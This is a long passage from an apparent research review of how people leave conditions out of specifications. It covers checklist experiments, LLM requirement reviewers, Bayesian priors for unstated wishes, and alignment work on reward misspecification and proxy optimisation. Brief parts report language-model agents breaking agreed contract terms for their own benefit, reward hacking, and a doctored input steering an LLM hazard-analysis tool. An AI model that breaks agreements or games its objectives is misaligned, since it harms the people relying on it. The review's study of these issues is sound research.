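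*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) again found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted incompletely but were less biased. People who knew less went by how hard it felt to think of more causes. Having to list more felt harder, which they took as a sign that few others remained. Those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled. Asking a novice to keep thinking could therefore produce a longer list and more misplaced confidence in it. Fox and Clemen likewise report that the bias they studied shrank as knowledge of the subject grew, although leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

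Specialists have also overlooked whole classes of hazard in real projects. Slovic and colleagues collected examples that resemble the omissions in the accident record. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that losing pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical control cables ran too close together. These are anecdotes, and newcomers might have missed the same hazards.

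None of these experiments could show whether experts leave things out because they seem obvious, since none asked an expert to write instructions for someone else. To test this directly, researchers could ask experienced and new staff at several clinics to specify the same booking system for an outside programmer, then compare their documents with an independently written list of conditions the specification should include. If obviousness matters as much as the tacit-knowledge literature implies, experienced staff would mention more of the rare conditions and fewer of the everyday ones than new staff.

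## Whether lists of past omissions find new ones

If people leave out the same kinds of condition in project after project, a list drawn from old projects should help reviewers find gaps in a new one. Leveson's criteria and the prompts in UL 4600 depend on this assumption. A fair test needs a comparison group that works without the list, because people who reread a document often find something anyway. It also needs a reference standard, an independent record of what is missing, so that researchers can count misses and false alarms. To show that the pattern transfers, the new project must also differ from those that supplied the list.

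### Categories, examples and warnings

Students who listed their objectives in choosing a business school left out about half of those they later ticked as relevant. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help people leave out fewer. They first asked students what mattered to them when buying a poster, showed them a list of 36 possible objectives, and asked why they had missed some. One student answered that they "didn't think about the obvious things". Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% described thinking too little.

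Category names might help people who think too narrowly. In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed what they wanted from a dissertation topic. They then received a second page with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added an average of 4.5 objectives to the 7.25 they had already written. They later ticked an average of 21.9 objectives as relevant on a master list. Of these, 9.6 matched their first attempt and another 2.9 matched only the second. The extra page raised their coverage of the relevant objectives from 44% to 57%, but a second page without headings might also have helped.

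In the second experiment, 158 business students had only one attempt. Some saw blank lines, some saw category headings, and some saw four sample objectives followed by blank lines. The headings raised the average number of objectives written from 9.2 to 12.7. However, students in both groups then recognised an average of 7.9 more objectives on the master list, so the headings had not reduced the number they left out.

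The samples did not help. Students given the four samples wrote 10.45 objectives after an adjustment for those samples, not significantly more than the 9.2 written by students with blank lines. They also recognised 10.8 more on the master list. The researchers suspect that the samples fixed students' attention on similar objectives. But much of the increase could be explained if students didn't count the printed samples as their own when matching, because students without samples thought of 2.24 of those four themselves.

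In the third experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for a summer internship and then received one of six requests to add more:

| Second request | Share who added any | Average number added |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 20% | 0.55 |
| The same, with a warning | 88% | 2.77 |
| Warning, add at least three | 87% | 3.08 |
| Warning, add at least six | 94% | 3.90 |
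| Warning, add at least nine | 87% | 4.87 |
| Warning, with category names | 81% | 3.56 |

The warning was that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that most can think of more. With it, participants added five times as many objectives, even though it gave no hint of what was missing. Category names produced no statistically reliable gain beyond the warning. Participants rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9), so the additions were not just filler.

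Part of a checklist's benefit may therefore come from convincing reviewers that something is missing. An experiment that compares a checklist with no help can't separate this from the benefit of the questions themselves. But the master list still brought out many relevant objectives after the most successful requests, so a detailed list adds something that effort alone does not, at least when its compilers wrote it for the decision at hand.

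### Checklists and assigned procedures

*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested lists on real specifications. Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, reviewed descriptions of a water-level monitor for a steam generator and a cruise control for a car. The researchers had found 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, none of them planted. The faults included omissions as well as ambiguous, inconsistent and incorrect statements.

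Every reviewer received a short classification of faults, which divided omissions into missing functions, performance, environment and interfaces. "Ad hoc" reviewers received nothing else. Checklist reviewers also received detailed questions from several industrial checklists, such as how the system handles input that arrives faster than the system can process it. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault. One scenario covered inconsistent data types, another incorrect functions, and another missing or ambiguous functions.

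Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The teams found these shares of the known faults on average:

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
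| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

The checklist did not help either group, and the professionals did significantly worse with it than without it. Each figure for the professionals comes from only two team reviews, so its size is uncertain. The reviewers without the checklist still had the classification of faults, so the experiment compared a short list with a long one. It suggests that adding questions to a general list may not help, but it does not show that lists are useless.

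Scenarios, which gave each reviewer a narrower job and a definite way of doing it, did better even though the researchers estimated that they addressed only about half of the faults covered by the checklist. In their meetings, the professional teams found an average of 5.0% of the known faults for the first time, but failed to record another 6.7% that a member had already found. The difference between these rates was not statistically significant, but the unrecorded faults show that a team can leave a gap off its final list even after a reviewer has noticed it.

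The only two clear successes with the scenarios came from the researchers who had developed them. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, by Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, found no evidence that scenarios worked better among 30 participants in Bari. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, by Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), lists two other studies that used the same documents. One, in Linköping with 24 participants, also found no advantage. In the other, at Strathclyde with 50, scenarios beat the checklist on the cruise-control document but not on the water-level one.

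A combined analysis of the five studies found that the effect varied too much between them for a single average to describe it. It suggested that the American studies may have done better because their participants knew the notation better, or because cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones. The Strathclyde result fits poorly with the second explanation, because the scenarios there helped only on the cruise-control document. But if either explanation is right, how well a procedure for finding omissions works depends on what the reviewer already knows.

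Experiments with a related technique, perspective-based reading, had mixed results too. Reviewers read a document as a user, a designer or a tester would, on the assumption that each role will find different faults. Regnell and colleagues tested this assumption with 30 students, ten in each role, and found no significant difference between the roles in the faults they detected. In an earlier study at the University of Maryland, the technique helped reviewers with little or moderate experience but did not significantly help those with a lot.

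### The safety checklist on spacecraft and flight displays

Lutz first compared the plain-English version of Leveson's criteria with safety-related errors that engineers had already found while testing spacecraft. Lutz and colleagues describe this as a check of whether the questions addressed the causes of those errors. This is an easier test than whether the questions help a reviewer find new errors. An analyst who knows that a sensor sent bad data can easily match the error to a question about bad data. A reviewer who doesn't know this has to ask the question about the right input and recognise that the answer is inadequate.

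The later test on cockpit displays, by Lutz and colleagues, came closer to discovery. Their expanded checklist had 46 items, and they worked on requirements for a planned family of displays before anyone had designed it. They applied 28 items to one part of the software and five to a more complicated part. By building a model of the requirements and working through these items, they found 34 issues:

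- The project resolved 11 by updating its requirements or its description of the product family.
- Nine were open questions about what a requirement should be. For example, no requirement stated that an icon must reappear once an error had cleared.
- Documents for other software or details of the design already answered eight.
- Six were the analysts' own misunderstandings or errors.

Of the 34 issues, 20 (59%) exposed a gap or an unsettled question. The analysts were new to flight displays and relied on the project's experts to review their questions quickly. This supports the idea that an outsider with a good list can notice missing information that insiders take for granted. But no other group reviewed the same requirements without the checklist, and nobody had an independent count of the gaps, so the study can't show what share of the gaps the analysts found or how much the questions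 added.

The checklist did not directly address how the outside world behaves, so it would miss an assumption like the one about the Ariane rocket's horizontal speed unless a question about an input happened to reveal it.

Lutz and colleagues then searched for hazards by considering what each kind of wrong data or software failure would do. They found nine possible hazardous situations, including a display that shows the autopilot as disengaged when it is engaged. Based on this search, they also recommended requirements for ignoring brief failures and rejecting inconsistent displays. Using the checklist and the search together worked better than using the checklist alone.

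### Sentence templates and guide words

Some methods give people a place to state unwanted cases while they are still writing the requirements. Engineers at Rolls-Royce developed one called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which is a small set of sentence templates. It has a "When" template for ordinary events and an "If … then" template for unwanted ones. The designers of Kletz's fire-water alarm could have used the second template to write "If the isolation valve is closed, then the alarm shall sound."

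A reviewer who sees 50 "When" sentences and no "If" sentences has good reason to suspect something is missing. However, the template can't supply a cause the writer hasn't thought of.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes HAZOP (hazard and operability study) as structured brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. A team combines each intended function with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to explore how the function might deviate.

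The result depends on which quantity the team applies the guide words to. For the fire-water alarm, "less pressure" leads to the low-pressure condition that the designers had already covered. "No flow when someone opens a hydrant" leads the team to ask what could stop the water. A closed valve is an obvious answer, and the team can then ask whether the alarm would detect it. Like the questions about missing and late inputs, the guide words replace an open-ended list of causes with a short list of deviations, but somebody still has to choose the right quantity.

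### Language models as reviewers

A language model can go through a long checklist quickly, and researchers have begun to compare its answers with experts' answers. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from Anthropic and OpenAI 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three reviewers, two of them with decades of experience, had judged each requirement against criteria such as completeness, ambiguity and necessity. Each model repeated the task 100 times.

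In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found about ten of the experts' 30 issues (33%) and raised about ten false alarms, wrongly flagging 11% of the places where the experts saw no issue. GPT-5 found 47% of the issues but wrongly flagged 24% of the places without one. (The abstract attributes the 47% to the best Anthropic model, which conflicts with the detailed results.) Opus 4.7 was right in 74% of its judgements, but a model that never flagged anything would have scored the same.

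Opus 4.7 missed half of the completeness issues in a typical run, and the share ranged from none to all. The published rates imply that the experts judged only two of the 13 requirements incomplete, so this is a very small test. The finding that the model always missed unnecessary requirements rests on a single case. The newest models tested came out in April 2026, so the percentages do not show how well later models would do.

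Shefa and colleagues also tested whether each written requirement was complete, not whether whole requirements were missing. The deletion experiment by Parveen and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to a test for missing requirements. Statistics from comparable projects made the model in that experiment much better at spotting deleted categories. This suggests that a record of what others wrote can help a model find omissions, though only at the level of broad categories such as security.

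Hazard analysis tests whether a model can produce what is missing. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,000 cases from industrial safety analyses of cars. The models had to describe hazards and then grade the risks under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard. They often wrote plausible descriptions that left out circumstances critical to the hazard. For instance, a description of a sudden loss of power might not mention that the car is overtaking.

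The models graded the risks poorly. The best averaged an F1 score of 0.261 across the risk levels, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. Many errors came from misjudging controllability, which is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Boeing's engineers made a similar error about the pilots of the 737 MAX. Wu and colleagues used another language model to score the descriptions against the industrial references, and its scores agreed closely with experts' judgments.

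A reference standard of this kind can also have omissions. If a model raises a valid hazard that the original engineers missed, a strict comparison may count it as an error. *LLM assisted web application functional requirements generation* (2025) reports a small example from a mess hall management system, for which Claude suggested reminding the caretaker about unaddressed requests. The reference did not include this, but the researchers judged it useful and did not count it as redundant. Of the four models they tested, Claude covered the largest share of the reference but also added the most redundant material.

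*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a fast-growing literature on using language models for STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. The paper then applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model in this way. The hazards it identifies include a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. A safety team that relies on the tool's list of hazards would need to guard against both.

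### The cost of false alarms

A long list of possible omissions is useful only if somebody has time to check it. *MCeT* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to find errors in diagrams of how a system should behave, by comparing them with the written requirements. Before a final cross-check, the tool raised 1,096 real issues and 428 false ones. The cross-check increased the share of flags that were correct from 72% to 81%, but it removed 158 real issues along with 211 false ones.

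Whether that is a good bargain depends on the cost of a miss. Let c be the cost of checking one flag and L the loss when a real issue goes unnoticed. The cross-check saves the time needed to check 369 flags and loses 158 real issues, so it pays only if

369c > 158L

which means that L must be less than about 2.3 times c. If checking a flag takes ten minutes, the filter is worthwhile only when a missed issue costs less than about 23 minutes.

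A missed requirement usually costs far more than that. Shefa and colleagues cite estimates that an error costs about eight times as much to fix during design as during the requirements phase, and more than 1,500 times as much once the system is in use. These figures are a reason to keep doubtful flags, at least in safety-critical work. But this assumes that reviewers check every flag equally carefully. A reviewer who has just dismissed 20 false alarms may dismiss a real omission as well, which would make a longer list less useful.

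### From one domain to another

Specific questions help most where the reviewer would otherwise have to work out what to look for, as with pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe. The successful scenario experiments also support using specific instructions rather than general ones. But a specific question covers less, and the students who saw sample objectives may have become worse at thinking of others. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write their own list before consulting anyone else's.

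Specific questions are also harder to reuse. The students' master lists worked partly because the researchers had prepared a separate one for each decision. Porter and Votta strongly suspected that engineers would have to adapt their scenarios to each setting. In a NASA study that Regnell and colleagues summarise, individual reviewers who used perspective-based reading found more faults in documents about a cash machine and a parking garage, but not in NASA's own flight-dynamics documents. Simulated teams did better with both kinds of document.

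The closest example of a successful transfer is the safety checklist, which was applied first to spacecraft and then to cockpit displays. Both are aerospace systems that process streams of sensor data, so they fail in many of the same ways. The checklist's questions about input might well also reveal that a specification for a clinic's booking system doesn't say what to do when a message fails to arrive. They would not reveal that one patient can see another's appointments, because no input would be late, missing or out of range.

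## Turning the record into a prior

A reviewer can use a checklist to decide which questions to ask. If the record of past omissions also showed how often people leave out each kind of condition, an AI system could use those rates when it reads an instruction. Suppose a clinic asks an AI system to build its booking software and doesn't mention appointment reminders. The AI system has to judge whether the clinic doesn't want reminders or didn't think to ask for them. The omission rate can serve as its prior, the probability it starts from before considering anything else about this clinic.

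### How much silence reveals

Let p be the chance that someone wants a condition of a given kind, and let q be the omission rate, the share of wanted conditions of that kind that people fail to state. Assume that nobody states a condition they don't want. A condition can then be missing from the text for two reasons. Either the person wanted it and left it out, which has probability p × q, or the person didn't want it, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that the person wants an unmentioned condition is therefore

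pq / (pq + 1 − p)

The research on business students' objectives supplies both numbers. In the first study by Bond and colleagues, the master list had 28 items. The average student ticked 13.6 of them as relevant and had failed to produce 7.6 of those unaided. So p is 13.6/28, or about 0.49, and q is 7.6/13.6, or about 0.56. The formula gives

(0.486 × 0.559) / (0.486 × 0.559 + 0.514) ≈ 0.35

A direct count gives the same answer. The average student produced 6.0 of the 28 items, leaving 22 unlisted, and ticked 7.6 of those 22, or 35%. Both calculations use the same averages, so they have to agree. The count therefore checks the algebra but doesn't show that 35% would hold for other people or decisions.

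The answer depends heavily on the omission rate. With p still at 13.6/28:

| Omission rate q | Chance that the person wants an unmentioned item |
|---|---|
| 1 (people never state it) | 49% |
| 0.56 (the students' rate) | 35% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0 (people always state it) | 0% |

The reason is clearer in terms of odds. Before reading the text, the odds that the person wants the condition are p to 1 − p. The text's silence multiplies those odds by q. Silence is therefore some evidence that the person doesn't want it, unless q is 1, but the evidence is weak if people usually leave that kind of condition out.

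The exact omission rate matters even less when nearly everyone wants the condition. Suppose 999 clinics in 1,000 want patients' appointments kept private from other patients. Even if the clinics that want this say so nine times out of ten, so that q is only 0.1, a silent clinic still has a 99% chance of wanting it. An AI system can therefore get this right without an accurate omission rate, as long as it knows that almost all clinics want this privacy.

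The assumption that people never state unwanted conditions held for the students by design, because they matched their own entries only to items they had ticked. It doesn't always hold in real documents. In the NaPiRE survey, 14% of respondents documented security without calling it particularly important. If people state a share r of the conditions they don't want, the term 1 − p becomes (1 − p)(1 − r). With r at 0.1, the students' 35% rises to 37%, so small departures from the assumption have little effect.

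The choice of list affects the figure more. If the researchers had added 28 absurd items that no student would tick, the average student would have wanted 7.6 of 50 unlisted items, or 15%. The 35% probability applies only to items that a knowledgeable person thought worth listing.

### Guarding and asking

A probability alone doesn't tell the AI system what to do. Let m be the chance that the person wants the condition, h the harm if the system violates a condition the person wants, and g the cost of guarding against that. Guarding is worthwhile when

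m × h > g

Suppose the system is deciding whether to build a step that holds cancelled appointments until staff approve them for rebooking. Building the step takes 10 minutes. If the clinic wanted it and the system left it out, the clinic would lose 60 minutes. The expected harm of leaving it out is 21 minutes at m = 0.35, so the system should build it, but only about 5 minutes at m = 0.09, so it should not.

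The system could also ask. If it asks, it builds the step only when the answer is yes, which costs 3.5 minutes on average at m = 0.35. Without asking, its best option is to build the step every time, which costs 10. The answer therefore saves 6.5 minutes on average, and the question is worthwhile if it costs everyone involved less than that. In general, when guarding costs less than the harm and the answer is reliable, asking saves

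min(g, mh) − mg

At m = 0.09 a question still saves about 4 minutes, because it would catch the occasional clinic that wants the step. For the privacy of appointments, if a leak would waste 6,000 minutes, a guard takes 10 and m is 0.99, asking saves only a tenth of a minute, because the system would build the guard for almost any value of m. Questions help most where the system is unsure and a wrong guess in either direction would waste a lot of time.

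Guards do have drawbacks. The standard security paragraph that Andročec tested often led coding tools to add logins to applications that had no use for them. A system that guarded against everything would produce a lot of software with unneeded features.

An AI system also needs a reason to consider a condition. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on incomplete tasks, found that agents completed the least work when the goal had gaps and came closest to their normal completion rate when the constraints had gaps. A missing constraint doesn't stop the work, so an agent can finish without noticing it.

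### Why incident tables do not give the omission rate

The accident record is a biased source for q because it includes only omissions that led to an investigated accident. Suppose specifiers leave out two kinds of condition equally often, 1,000 times each. Omissions of the first kind lead to an investigated accident once in 100 cases, and omissions of the second kind once in 1,000. The incident table will then contain ten entries of the first kind and one of the second. A reader who treated the table's shares as omission rates would wrongly conclude that specifiers omit the first kind ten times as often.

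The expected number of entries for a kind is the product of p, q, the number of specifications that could have included it, and the chance that an omission leads to an accident that somebody investigates. A table of incidents shows only this product. More incidents would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not separate the four factors.

Investigators mostly look into serious harm, so a kind of omission that accounts for much of the table is fairly common and fairly dangerous. That makes the table closer to a ranking by expected harm, the m × h in the guarding rule, than to a list of probabilities. A team with time to check only a few things could still reasonably start at the top.

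An AI system that mistook the ranking for probabilities would count harm twice. If it took the ten-to-one ratio as a ratio of probabilities and then multiplied by a harm that was also ten times as large, it would give the first kind a hundred times the weight of the second, when the correct ratio is ten. Even as a ranking, the table is rough, because it includes a close call and a crash that kills 300 people as one entry each and omits any leak of patients' records that nobody discovers.

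Measuring q requires a sample chosen without regard to failure, so researchers could draw ordinary instructions at random. For each one, someone other than the writer would list conditions that might apply, including some the writer probably doesn't want. Before seeing the AI system's output, the writer would mark each condition as wanted, unwanted or unimportant. The researchers would then compare the marks with the original text. This applies the design of the students' experiment to specifications. Estimating q to within five percentage points would take up to about 380 wanted conditions of each kind, and more if many came from the same few people. The researchers would have to estimate harm separately and ask people other than the writer about it, since a clinic's manager, for example, can't speak for all its patients.

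### Rewards as evidence of what the designer wanted

Work on reward functions gives a precise form to the idea that an instruction is evidence of what someone wants, not a full definition of it. A reward function scores each thing a robot might do, and the robot tries to get the highest total. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She never thinks of lava, so her function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight through the lava.

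Their robot instead asks which true wishes could have led Alice to write this function, given the terrain she had in mind. The central formula describes how likely she is to write a particular function:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here w\* stands for the weights Alice truly gives to features such as grass and lava, w̃ for the weights she wrote down, and M̃ for the environment she was designing for. The robot's path is ξ, and φ(ξ) records how much of each feature the path contains. The expectation E is the average true value of the paths a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The equation means that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she would like in the environment she has in mind.

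The robot then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying this likelihood by a prior over what Alice might want:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) × P(w\*)

Alice's environment contains no lava, so a function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour there. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays at the prior when she doesn't mention it, as it does when q is 1.

In the experiments, the practice maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot chose paths that did well under the worst of the reward functions that were still plausible, and in the simple versions it reliably avoided the lava. It could do this from raw sensor readings, without a lava detector, but it did worse when a classifier first had to assign each patch to one of the familiar types.

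A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would even avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice had not mentioned it. A prior drawn from past omissions might help. If the robot treats unmentioned terrain as equally likely to be good or bad, its average estimate of the terrain's value is zero, and a robot that planned by averages would drive through the lava. If the record shows that people leave out prohibitions on hot or fragile things more often than wishes to visit them, the average falls below zero for those things alone, though the robot would still have to recognise that lava is hot.

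The formula also assumes that designers' errors are independent, and the researchers call for models of systematic bias. An omission rate for each kind of condition would be one simple model. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps the original assumption that the written reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots, treating the user's prompt as the written reward and the user's intention as the true one. The gap between them contains requirements the user never stated, constraints the user assumed, and alternatives the user rejected without saying so.

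### What optimisation does to unmentioned attributes

A second line of work concerns how much damage an omission can do. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a set of attributes, all of which a person values. The person gives a robot a proxy, a substitute goal that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another.

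Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. This happens because the robot gains nothing by preserving those attributes and can always convert what is left of them into attributes the proxy includes.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owners value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total value of 20. If the owners mention only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, optimisation pushes those two up to about 7.1 each and the other two down to zero, and the total falls to about 14.

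The second theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy makes the true value arbitrarily low. For every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. This condition holds if and only if, for every u and every incomplete proxy, optimisation eventually brings the true value to u or below, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

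Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because the result also needs the low floor. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty compete for resources, and the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 3, optimising the proxy reduces their total value from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can fall by only 2 before it reaches its minimum of zero. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, although proxies can fail in the same way with those measures.

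Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard when nobody has a list of those attributes. Or the person can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it requires. This guarantees improvement if the steps are small and the robot doesn't waste resources. Omission data could help with the first remedy by suggesting which attributes people often want but seldom mention, so the robot can hold those constant.

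Filling every gap in a specification would still not guarantee a good outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute but weigh them differently from the person. They call a state optimising if no attribute can rise without another falling. If the person gives some optimising state a very low value, some proxy that includes every attribute leads to that state. For instance, an AI restaurant manager whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The result shows only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that estimating how likely they are would require a probability distribution over proxies, which their model lacks.

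### Wishes visible in the surroundings

An AI system can also learn about unstated wishes from the state of its surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) explains that people forget to say what a robot should not do because their surroundings already satisfy those wishes, so nothing brings them to mind. But the surroundings are also evidence of those wishes. If a room that people use every day contains an unbroken vase, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

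Their method simulates how people with different wishes would have acted, then infers which wishes best explain the present state of the room. It assumes that the robot knows how the world works and which features to look at. The robot learned to walk around a vase that its instructions didn't mention. It also learned that using up batteries was acceptable, because one battery was gone and a toy train was still running. Two other methods, which penalise change in general, treated putting a new battery in the train as a side effect to avoid.

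The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. A vase there would stay intact whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot had no evidence that they cared and broke it, while the two cautious methods avoided it. That test assumed the robot knew where the person had started. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the hand-built parts with learned ones, and their system reproduced a skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state.

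This kind of evidence would adjust p to the particular clinic. If the clinic's old software showed each patient only their own appointments, the new software should probably do the same, whatever the average clinic wants. But the old software provides no evidence about dangers it could never have caused, as with the far-away vase.

### Contracts and their implied terms

Lawyers have much more experience filling gaps than robot designers do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract that can't cover every situation. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase that appears in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and the worker expects a penalty or at least disapproval for breaking things. A robot whose reward function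 contains the same written terms has neither the implied terms nor that expectation.

They don't propose writing a fixed set of norms into the robot, because the right behavior depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. A single value of p for "do not break vases" would therefore be wrong in some situations. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify a reward for each.

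Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested how well readers can recover a missing contract term. They hid a clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and offered four possible answers. Lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and six language models 88%, where guessing would score 25%. The models still scored 68% when they saw only the contract's title, so much of their success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain.

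In a larger test with 119 contracts, the models were right 87% of the time. They scored 93.6% when the hidden clause matched the usual legal or commercial default and 59.8% when it departed from it, although another model judged which clauses matched. A good prior therefore helps with ordinary wishes and misleads about unusual ones, but even in the unusual cases the models used the rest of the text to correct it more often than not.

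The readers knew that the parties had agreed on something and only had to work out what. A reader of a real specification also has to judge whether there was a wish at all, so these scores can't replace p or q. Arbel and Hoffman also acknowledge that the clauses people write down may differ from those they leave out. People tend to write down what isn't obvious, which would make real gaps easier to fill than the hidden clauses. But gaps that reach a court may involve events nobody foresaw, which would make them harder to fill.

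An AI system may also infer what an agreement implies but not act on it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents tended to break even agreed terms when doing so benefited them, though explicit prohibitions reduced this.

### Spacecraft engineers and chatbot users

One objection to using the historical record is that most of the evidence concerns trained engineers who wrote long documents for critical systems. Somebody who types one line into a chatbot wants different things, spends less effort and expects it to fill in more.

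The objection is right about the numbers, but it applies more to p than to q. Suppose a user wants 14 conditions and states one of them, so q is 13/14. If p is 0.49, the chance that the user wants an unmentioned condition is 47%, compared with 49% if the user never stated any. For very short instructions, the omission rate q is so high that its exact value hardly matters, and the estimate depends almost entirely on what users of this sort want. The spacecraft record can provide kinds of condition to consider, such as a message that arrives late, but it can't show how much a person who wants a recipe app cares about them.

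For longer instructions q matters again, and an AI system could start from a borrowed figure and revise it. Suppose it gives the students' rate of 0.56 the weight of ten observations, then learns that its own user left out 18 of 20 wanted conditions. The revised rate is

(5.6 + 18) / (10 + 20) ≈ 0.79

The borrowed figure loses influence as the system learns about this user. Its starting weight is a matter of judgement, and ten is only an illustration.

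### Deliberate silence

A prior can also lead a system to fill a gap the user left on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for deliberately leaving a term out of a contract. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, for example, or prefer to let a court decide later with better information. A user may likewise leave something open because any result would do, or because they considered a condition and rejected it.

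Suppose the clinic runs a support group whose members like to see who else is coming. The manager leaves out any rule about hiding names because she doesn't want one. An AI system that puts the chance that a clinic wants names hidden at 99% will hide them anyway, and it will make this mistake with every unusual clinic, however accurate the system is on average. The people with the most unusual wishes will have to correct it most often.

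The surrounding text can reduce the problem. Having written two pages on privacy and covered every other case, the manager would probably have stated a rule about names if she had wanted one. The relevant q is then much lower than for a manager who never mentions privacy. People reason the same way in conversation. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners infer that probably not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". An omission rate for a whole category of conditions doesn't account for this, so researchers would need to record how fully each document covers the subject around the gap.

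An explicit statement should also outrank the prior, and an AI system can make its assumptions easy to reverse. It could hide the names by default, tell the manager it has done so and give her a setting to show them. This takes little effort, and it lets her decide when it suits her instead of being overridden without knowing.

### Omissions outside every listed kind

The most serious objection is that the formula covers only conditions somebody has already thought of. A system can calculate a probability for each of 500 known kinds of condition and still assign none to the 501st. The students who saw a fault tree with missing branches similarly underestimated "all other problems", and a precise-looking set of probabilities could make that category easier to forget.

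Statisticians can use the Good-Turing rule to estimate how much a list is missing. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. If a random sample of 200 omissions included 10 that were each the only example of their kind, about 5% of future omissions would be of kinds not yet on the list. But the rule doesn't estimate how much harm those omissions would do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a single unlisted attribute is enough for disaster if it can fall far enough and the AI system optimises hard enough.

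In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion about very capable systems. They give conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the system is competent enough. To make such an objective safe, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Omission rates for a few hundred kinds of condition would provide some of it, but surely not enough. Marklund et al. instead propose limiting the AI system's capabilities, and they prove that the right limit both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

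Other safeguards that don't depend on a list include making changes in small steps, keeping them reversible and letting people revise the goal as they see results. Another is caution in unfamiliar situations. In the lava experiment, the robot became cautious because the terrain was unlike anything in its training, so it didn't have to identify the danger. A prior could reduce how often an AI system needs these safeguards for ordinary requests, where most gaps are of familiar kinds. But it isn't a reason to remove them, because they exist for cases missing from the data.

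## How current AI systems handle what was left unsaid

When a request leaves something out, a language model can guess or ask the user. Today's models fill gaps using habits learned in training, not by looking up how often writers omit a given detail. Researchers usually measure these habits by writing a full set of requirements, hiding some of them from the model, and checking its work against the full set.

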